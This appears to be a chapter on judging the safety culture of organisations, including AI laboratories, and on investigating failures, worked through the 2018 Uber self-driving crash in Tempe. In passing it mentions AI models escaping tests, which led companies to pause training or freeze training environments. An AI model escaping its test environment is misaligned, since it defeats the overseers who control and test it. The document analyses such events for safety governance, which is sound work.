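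Many assessors turn such material into a judgement using a scheme from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who classified organisations by how they handle information. In a *pathological* organisation, people hide bad news because managers punish whoever brings it. In a *bureaucratic* one, they send it through the proper channels, where it may get lost. In a *generative* one, people look for it and managers thank them. The psychologist Patrick Hudson added two types to make a five-step ladder and renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative". In the table, a remote worker at the invented robotaxi company reports that a question about school buses is confusing.

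| Step | What happens to the report |
|---|---|
| Pathological | The supervisor tells the worker to stop complaining |
| Reactive | Nobody acts until a car passes a bus, and then the company rewrites the question overnight |
| Calculative | The report gets a number and appears in a monthly total, and the question stays as it is |
| Proactive | The software team rewrites the question and tests similar ones before they cause trouble |
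| Generative | The worker talks to the author of the question, who fixes it through the normal review and tells other teams why |

The ladder makes a vague idea concrete and lets managers see what the next step would involve. But it assumes steady progress from one step to the next, and a single score can hide large differences between departments. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, also found that the same behaviour can appear at both ends of the ladder. People in a pathological organisation break rules freely because only the result counts, while people in a generative one do so because managers trust them to know when a rule does not fit.

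### Whether a good score means fewer accidents

*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. "Robust" here means that the link keeps appearing, not that it is strong.

Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both measures followed a bell curve, the group with the better climate in a randomly chosen pair would have fewer injuries about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation varied a lot between settings, and in some it may have been zero or slightly positive. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of injuries, with a correlation of −0.30.

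Injuries also predicted later climate, with a correlation of −0.29. People who have seen a colleague get hurt tend to rate their employer's safety lower, so when researchers compare a survey with past accidents, the ratings partly reflect those accidents. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found the opposite pattern, with a stronger correlation for injuries after the survey (−0.33) than for injuries before it (−0.22). Climate and injuries probably influence each other, and neither analysis shows clearly which effect is stronger. Even when the survey comes first, a correlation does not prove that a poor climate causes injuries, because something else, such as a staff shortage, could cause both.

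The choice of questions can exaggerate the link between safety climate and injuries. About half of the questionnaires that included irrelevant material asked how risky the job was, but a job such as firefighting is dangerous even under excellent managers. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found in *Workplace Safety* that climate was more strongly associated with injuries when measured for groups than for individuals, so an assessor should compare teams.

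Beus and colleagues also found that surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period. The average period was about nine months. A two-year-old survey is therefore weak evidence about any company, especially one that has grown as quickly as the AI laboratories.

These correlations concern injuries to workers, many of them minor, and an organisation can prevent such injuries while its risk of a disaster grows. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, visiting executives congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. At an AI laboratory, injury counts would mostly record office accidents, such as falls on the stairs.

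The Snorre Alpha accident makes high scores on safety culture surveys look even less reassuring. In 2004, Statoil lost control of a well on the Snorre Alpha platform off Norway, and gas engulfed the platform but did not catch fire. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) argue that a culture of optimising business performance led to the accident. The crew had taken part in a safety culture survey a year earlier. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the accident and found that its results were the opposite of what the investigators found.

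The other case is a Dutch air force squadron, where 31 of the 76 members completed a survey in 2013. They chose which of five descriptions, one for each step of Hudson's ladder, best fitted their work. The results showed a good balance between safety and the mission, and an open atmosphere. A few weeks after the survey, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a lamp post with its rotor while taxiing. The investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the post but not mentioned it, and that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

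Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that if the survey predicted anything, it was the opposite of what it found. One accident cannot support such a general claim. The researchers themselves matched the investigators' findings to steps on the ladder, and investigators who know that a helicopter has hit a post will concentrate on faults. The survey was too pessimistic on one subject. It suggested that crews would not turn down a risky training mission, but this crew had refused an unsafe parking spot. With a correlation as weak as −0.24, some highly rated groups will have accidents anyway. The two cases are still a good reason not to accept a high score as proof of safety.

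### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the freezing weather forecast for the next day. NASA's managers challenged the engineers, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them.

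After years of work on the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved were competent, had followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. She rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. The design had assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings at all. When it did so on an early flight, engineers investigated, decided that there was enough margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged O-rings, they accepted more damage. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*, the process by which an organisation comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet.

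*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but by 1986 the engineers who wanted to stop the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

The shuttle's record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. It had flown 24 times without disaster, but even with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight, 24 successes in a row would happen about once in 20 attempts. The engineers' argument that evening also relied on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both cold and warm weather. The pattern became obvious when the presidential commission later included the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F (17°C)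 or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

An assessor can look for normalisation by listing every exception that the organisation has approved more than once. For each, the records should show the original limit, who moved it, and whether they did so because they had learned something new or only because no harm had occurred. The warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in look like a similar pattern, but they came within about six weeks, which is a short time for habits to form. A failure to pass on information explains those events at least as well.

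### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

Even an organisation whose staff are careful and follow the rules may not be able to avoid disaster forever. After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that trouble spreads fast and there is little slack to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A large group of AI agents that share tools and act faster than anyone can follow probably has both properties too.

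Perrow saw no easy organisational remedy. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. More safeguards may not help either, because they add complexity.

Researchers led by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied instead organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) was an early attempt to apply their work to AI. It lists five traits of these *high-reliability organisations*. The right-hand column gives a suggested check for each trait at an AI company.

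| Trait | What people do | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | Did anyone investigate the last harmless escape from a test? |
| Reluctance to simplify | Ask several kinds of expert to interpret the same event | Did anyone outside the security team review the alert? |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing | Can the company list every model that is running tonight? |
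| Commitment to resilience | Practise dealing with surprises | When was the last unannounced drill, and what went wrong? |
| Under-specified structures | Let the person with the right expertise decide, and let anyone halt the work | Has a junior employee ever stopped a run? |

Williams and Yampolskiy explain that such organisations might escape Perrow's dilemma by leaving decisions to people on the spot while using a strong common culture to keep everyone's goals the same. The evidence for this idea is weaker than its popularity suggests, because researchers mostly studied organisations with good records and could not tell how many unsuccessful ones had the same traits.

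The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although he had expected high-reliability theory to do well because no accidental nuclear war had happened. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

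Here a safeguard created the danger, as Perrow would have predicted. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. He also found that the military often learned little from such events, partly because people protected their units' reputations. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that the officer on the runway is the kind of recovery the theory describes. Near misses alone cannot show which theory is right, because each includes both a failure and a recovery, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

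Williams and Yampolskiy explain how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile normal accident theory with high reliability theory by looking at change over time. An organisation may begin with the five traits of high reliability and handle its problems well. Over the years, its good record makes people complacent, and practical drift separates their work from the procedures. If an emergency then forces the organisation's parts to work closely together again, they can't, and the kind of accident Perrow described follows. The practical advice to keep checking for drift is sound. But the reconciliation is hard to test as a theory, because after any accident its supporters can say that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

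Calling an accident "inevitable" also leaves open how likely it is in any given period. An accident with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening within 30 years, while one with a 0.01% chance each year has a 0.3% chance. Both will happen eventually, but a regulator could reasonably forbid the first system and license the second.

### Evidence on AI companies

Dietterich concluded from this research that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. His example was police facial recognition in South Wales, which found 234 people with outstanding warrants at 15 events and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to check each match could cope with this rate of false alarms, but an officer using the same software in a body camera while facing an armed person could not.

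He also proposed that AI systems should monitor their human teams for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations. This seems less wise, because people who know that software is assessing them for overconfidence may become more careful about what they say, and the organisation would then learn of fewer problems.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories show all four of the mechanisms behind earlier disasters:

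- **Production pressure:** competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay.
- **False assurance from past success:** each release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on releases.
- **Weakening of independent oversight:** the companies write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them.

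The argument is plausible, but it is an analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters, so their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They concede that their evidence about AI also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". To distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance, they propose comparing successive versions of a company's safety policy. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, but follow competitive events and loosen the rules if deviance is becoming normal.

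*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has the best material for such a test. It scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The criteria below bear most directly on culture and on who makes decisions.

| Criterion | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
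| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Most of the 12 at 10% or lower |
| Awareness of risk in daily work | NVIDIA, 75% | Eight at 10% or lower |
| Senior executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine at 10% or lower |
| Rules for deciding on a release | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere, 10% |

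Published documents are weak evidence of behaviour. For example, xAI scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up and 50% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk. But it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, after it had promised in its policy to share them. Stelling and colleagues' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the policy of G42, one of the high scorers.

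The revisions give some support to Barkett's worry. An xAI draft from February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those limits in cybersecurity tests, and the final policy, published in August, omitted them. That sequence fits normalisation better than learning, though xAI may have had a good unpublished reason. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors continued, but it explained its reasoning at length. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, although a company that is lowering its standards can also write a good explanation.

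Former employees know more about daily practice. Barkett and colleagues name three who left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, who had led its research on aligning future AI systems, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

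These accounts deserve weight because all three people saw the work and gave up good jobs. But they worked at one company on related problems, so they aren't independent witnesses, and people who resign in protest do not represent everyone who stayed. Their evidence is also more than two years old. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied at the time that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

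The companies can reasonably object to the scoring. Their internal practices may be stronger than their documents, and they have a motive to publish less because California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own policies. The scoring also measured them against ideals from industries that have had decades to develop. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

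Some companies have also accepted disruption to their work, as Anthropic did when it froze its training environments and OpenAI did when it paused training. Both published detailed accounts of failures that embarrassed them. These actions are better evidence of a company's safety culture than any policy. On Hudson's ladder, OpenAI's pauses look reactive because they followed escapes, while Anthropic's freeze looks closer to proactive because it followed problems the company had found itself. Outsiders cannot place either company with much confidence, because the companies chose what to disclose.

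### Why a company can't install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. A manager who concludes from all this that the company should buy a survey, appoint an official critic and climb the ladder may be making that mistake. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether that works depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a large one.

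In experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate has had limited effects when the others knew the dissent was an exercise. An official critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence may only make decisions look better examined than they are.

Despite this strong objection to shortcuts, Kroll and colleagues think organisations can still act. They point to the *error budget*, which engineers who run large internet services use to decide when to stop launching new features. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. When the service has used up its budget, engineers postpone launches. Leaders can usually overrule this, but the organisation deliberately makes it hard to do so, for instance by requiring a written review.

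An AI company could adopt a similar rule, such as no new release while more than three severe alerts remain unexplained. Engineers could then cite an agreed limit when asking for a delay. But leaders must agree to the rule and keep to it even when a competitor is about to launch. Where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

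### Outside audit and the White House commitments

An outside auditor can see records that a company does not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would have access to governance records and would interview staff. They would monitor fast-changing things such as software settings continuously, and review slower-changing ones such as safety culture periodically.

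The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. But they recognise the main dangers, that audits become a formality and that companies choose lenient auditors. Oversight can weaken considerably even under a government regulator. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees acting as the regulator's representatives did much of the safety analysis, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

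Six companies have now promised to use outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists Musk's company as SpaceX, the signatories agreed the following dates on 3 December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls.
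- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" for an independent committee of the board to meet and review compliance.

The accord is voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that it seems to have no legal force. The government's AI task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, in October, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

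The commitments are still an advance for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, whose published policies scored zero on internal audit. Much will depend on what the auditors may examine. The White House describes their task as monitoring model safety, which need not include promotions, bonuses or who can delay a release. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An auditor who cannot interview staff in private or publish an unwelcome conclusion will not add much to what the companies already say about themselves.

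### A one-page assessment

A small team with access to records and staff could work through this page in a few weeks.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does bad news travel? | Dates for five known problems, from the first sighting to the first decision | Weeks passed, or nobody can reconstruct the dates |
| Who can delay a release? | Every delay and every overruled objection in the past two years | There were none |
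| Do people study near misses? | Ten recent reports, and the changes that followed | Most cases came to light through outsiders |
| Which limits have moved? | Each exception approved more than once, with the reason | "It hasn't caused a problem so far" |
| What do managers reward? | Bonus rules, promotion rates, and the careers of the last people to object | The objectors have left or lost influence |
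| Do staff believe the promises? | A short anonymous survey, then private interviews that include contractors and people who have left | Many neutral answers, or nobody will talk |
| Do people work as the procedures describe? | A day spent watching one team | The team has never seen the procedure |
| Will leaders accept a loss? | The last three decisions that cost money for the sake of safety | All three followed bad publicity |

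The team should not combine the answers into a single score, because a good survey result does not make up for a safety department that can't delay anything. The team should repeat the assessment at least once a year. After a serious incident, it should expect the survey answers to get worse for a while even if nothing else has changed.

An assessment has probably become a formality if:

- managers choose the interviewees or sit in on the interviews;
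- the assessor reports to the executive whose department is under review;
- the scope covers whether procedures exist and leaves out whether they work;
- the official critic has never changed a decision;
- the score rises every year while the recommendations stay the same;
- the report is very long but does not identify any decision that should have gone differently;
- a bad result leads the organisation to change the test.

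## Investigating a failure beyond the last person to act

An investigation can trace a single failure in much more detail than an assessment of safety culture, which has to cover a whole organisation. Investigators often stop too early, at the last person to act, because that person is easy to identify and has usually made a mistake. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone when she should have been watching the road, but several of the best remedies would have worked whatever she was doing.

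At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and the group's self-driving software, still in development, was driving. A lone operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

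An investigation of such a failure has seven steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs, updates or restarts the system.
2. Build a timeline that includes the machine, the people and earlier management decisions.
3. Reconstruct what each person knew at the time.
4. Ask why each action made sense to the person who took it.
5. Trace the conditions behind those actions upward, to supervisors, managers and regulators.
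6. Test each causal claim.
7. Write recommendations that a named person or body can carry out.

Investigators rarely get through these steps in one pass, because a question about a manager's decision often sends them back for more evidence.

### Evidence and the timeline

Some evidence disappears within hours. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but the supervisor who came to the scene did not ask the operator to take one. A police specialist examined her and found no grounds for a test. The NTSB ruled out impairment partly on that basis, a reasonable conclusion but a less certain one than a blood test would have allowed.

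For an AI system, the first things to save are usually the exact software version, its settings and prompts, the logs, and a copy of what the operator's screen showed. An engineer who installs a fix the same night can unintentionally destroy much of this evidence.

Investigators can use records to correct people's accounts. The Tempe operator told investigators her own phone had been in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and streaming records showed a programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

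Records can mislead too. In the dashboard video, the woman comes into view only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited at the same hour could see the street much more easily than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car at 5 miles per hour could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That figure is an upper limit, because the officer was moving slowly and knew somebody would be there. Green notes in *Death By Uber Part 2* that the NTSB and the police differed on sight distance, so even a physical measurement may need an independent check.

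The timeline below uses the car's data and video.

| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | No sign of the woman yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
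| 1.5 seconds | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |
| Impact, at 39 mph | – | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

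The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never classed her as a pedestrian, so the common summary that mentions only the detection is misleading. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

In the last 1.2 seconds, the software behaved as designed. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. By then hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber was relying on the operator to act in an emergency, but the software alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, too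 late for anyone to respond.

### Hindsight bias

Investigators know the outcome, and this distorts their view of what people could have foreseen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told of a different outcome also rated that outcome as more likely than those who did not know the result.

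In a further experiment, Fischhoff told people the result and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that result as more likely than people who hadn't been told did. Warning investigators about hindsight bias is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better precaution is to give a colleague only the facts available before a decision and ask what they would have done.

A related problem is outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2024) describes how it leads people to regret sound decisions that turned out badly and to take pride in unsound ones that turned out well. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. If nobody had died, an auditor might have praised the change for its efficiency.

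The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. This could easily be hindsight, so it needs support from evidence from before the crash. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they routinely met real ones, so the company knew about the hazard while it was testing software that did not allow for it. But there is no similar evidence that anyone at Uber foresaw how the repeated changes of classification would combine with the one-second delay.

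### Why each action made sense

Explaining the operator's actions does not excuse them. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the company had taught her to keep her hands close to the wheel and her foot above the brake. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes in all. The last time, she looked away for about five seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet.

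She had also completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the video of her at work. Her experience gave her reason to believe that the car could handle the route and that nobody was monitoring her.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is probably right. But the programme was already playing before the car reached a public road, which suggests that she had decided in advance that she could watch it, and that her attention did not simply fade during a dull drive. If so, she had probably learned from earlier shifts that little would happen. Video of those shifts could have confirmed this.

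The *substitution test*, which the psychologist Neil Johnston proposed in 1995, helps investigators distinguish a personal failing from a problem with the job. They imagine replacing the person involved with somebody of similar training and experience, and ask whether the replacement would probably have done the same. If so, dismissing the original person will not prevent a repeat.

The evidence from Tempe is mixed on whether another operator would have done the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. It rarely checked videos, and usually only after a reported problem, so the true number was probably higher. That makes phone use look like a problem with the job. But many operators may never have watched a programme while driving, and the 18 cases do not show how common such a serious violation was.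 Reviewing a random sample of stored video from other operators' shifts would be a far better way to find out than imagining what they would have done.

The same question applies to people who were not in the car. Uber's engineers had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After a new tablet made it easier to record events, managers removed the second operator, which let them run more cars. Arizona asked companies for a written safety statement only if nobody was in the car, which suggests that officials saw the operator as a safeguard.

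Each of these decisions is easier to defend if the other safeguards work. The engineers could rely on an attentive operator, and the managers on a simpler task. Nobody seems to have had the job of considering the decisions together. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety management, without experience in it.

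### Tracing the causes upward

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can be active failures or latent conditions.

At Tempe the slices included the software's predictions, its emergency braking, Volvo's braking, the operator, the second operator and the video checks. Uber had removed two of them and seldom used a third. The model is useful mainly for revealing this, because an investigator who looks only at the operator would not ask which other defences used to be there. But it does not explain why the holes existed or how they were connected. Removing the second operator, for instance, took away a lookout and also made it easier for the remaining operator to use her phone unseen.

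#### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's model into a coding scheme. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it for aviation accidents, and it has 19 categories on four levels. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied it to the Tempe crash. Their coding included:

- **Unsafe acts:** the operator allegedly watched a programme, and the pedestrian did not use the crossing.
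- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** Uber had disabled Volvo's safety system, the software misclassified the woman, and the operator had competing tasks.
- **Unsafe supervision:** Uber gave one operator too much to do and did not plan for risky behaviour by operators.
- **Organisational influences:** Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme.

The codes let an organisation count causes across many incidents. If inadequate supervision appears in 30 of 40 reports, retraining the people who made the errors is unlikely to be the best use of money. The scheme's original four levels stop at the company, so this analysis does not cover Arizona's rules. Later versions have added government.

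#### AcciMap

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen designed AcciMap to show how decisions at different levels of society affect each other. The analyst lists every person and organisation that shares responsibility for safety, places their decisions on levels from government down to equipment, and draws arrows between them. Stanton and colleagues listed 19 at Tempe and mapped 39 decisions, actions and events.

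One chain of causes began in California, which insisted that Uber needed a permit to test its cars and revoked their registrations when the company disagreed. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test there. Arizona required no application for a car with an operator inside, so Uber never had to justify its staffing to the state. This chain matters because any fix Uber made to its own practices would leave the next company free to test in the same way.

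The map also shows how errors in the evidence can spread. Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary report and news articles, and wrote that the road had no lighting. The NTSB later found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit the woman's path well enough. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that the Volvo system was disabled because of worries about an erratic ride, while the final report gives radar interference and conflicting brake commands as the reasons. That changes the remedy, because accepting a rougher ride would not have made the two systems compatible.

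#### CAST

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Investigators use the same kind of control structure as in STPA, and ask what each controller was responsible for, what it believed and what information it lacked. The table applies those questions to the NTSB's findings.

| Controller | Responsibility | Missing or unused information |
|---|---|---|
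| Driving software | Predicting and avoiding collisions | The object's earlier positions, discarded at each change of classification |
| Operator | Watching the road and taking over | Any alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Making sure that operators watched the road | Video of the operators, which supervisors rarely reviewed |
| Arizona | Protecting the public during tests | A safety plan from the company, which the state did not require |
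| NHTSA | Vehicle safety standards | Safety reports from every developer, since reporting was voluntary |

Every row describes a controller with too little feedback, but Stanton and colleagues concluded from their own CAST analysis that the failures were mainly of control, not feedback. The final report gives more reason to emphasise feedback, especially the unwatched video and the late alert. Emphasising feedback also leads to more specific remedies than "improve oversight". For example, a manager who lacks a measure of attention needs somebody to produce one.

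### How far to trust these methods

Stanton and colleagues compared eight accident analysis methods on the Tempe crash and recommended AcciMap for road investigations. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels of the system, from equipment to government. AcciMap also met six of seven principles about how accidents happen, more than any other method.

The comparison is more useful as a set of worked examples than as a ranking. The seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's high score may be no surprise. They rated the methods' practicality using their own expertise, and they found little published evidence on whether most of the methods are reliable or valid. The comparison also uses only one crash, which is not enough to show which method finds the true causes most often.

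Researchers have tested HFACS more than most methods by having several people code the same material and comparing their codes. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) gave air traffic controllers and human factors specialists a training workbook and 14 incident reports from military air traffic control. Agreement on the categories was low in both groups, despite their professional expertise.

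O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional layer of granularity*, tested a US military version of HFACS, which has 147 detailed codes, with 123 naval aviators. The aviators agreed reasonably well on most of the codes that did not apply, but not on the codes that at least half of them thought applied. It is easy to agree on codes that do not apply. If two analysts each choose seven of the 147 codes and have none in common, they still agree that the other 133 codes, or 90% of the total, do not apply, even though their explanations of the accident are completely different.

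Other studies have found better reliability. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), Ergai, Cohen and colleagues had 125 safety professionals code 95 causes after a two-day workshop, and found the scheme reliable. In Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues' *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, three trained analysts coded 1,137 interruptions to hospital work and reached a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers. Most reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher with more training.

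HFACS's creators took part in the review and in the study of 125 professionals, so they have an interest in the result. The professionals also received causes already extracted from accident reports, five for each category. A real investigator must first decide what counts as a cause, and much of the disagreement probably arises there. In the Tempe analysis, for example, Stanton and colleagues coded the operator's excessive workload as "inadequate supervision", but it would fit "planned inappropriate operations" at least as well. An organisation that wants to compare totals from year to year should have two people code each report separately and publish how often they agree.

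A small team investigating one serious failure could reasonably begin with an AcciMap to see how far up the causes go, then use CAST to examine the controllers whose beliefs mattered most. HFACS is more useful to an organisation with dozens of incidents to compare.

### Testing a causal claim

An arrow on a causal diagram is a hypothesis. Investigators test it by asking whether the outcome would probably have been different without the supposed cause, and by looking for an experiment, a simulation or a comparison with similar cases. The evidence on the main claims about Tempe varies widely.

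| Claim | Test | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own braking would have prevented or softened the crash | In Volvo's simulation, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three | Good, though it assumed ideal sensors |
| An attentive operator could have prevented it | Sight lines and braking tests gave her two to four seconds to notice and start to respond | Good |
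| Better prediction would have prevented it | In Uber's simulation, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact | Moderate, since Uber wrote that software after the crash |
| A second operator would have prevented it | The NTSB reasoned that a second person could spot hazards and remind the first of her duties | Plausible but untested |
| A better safety culture would have prevented it | No direct test is possible | Hard to judge |

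Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supported the first claim by staging the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The independent test was valuable because Volvo had an interest in the result of its own simulation.

The claim about the second operator deserves some caution, because in experiments by Skitka's group, pairs of people did no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's mistakes. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have made it much harder to watch television, and that may have mattered more than having a second person watch for mistakes.

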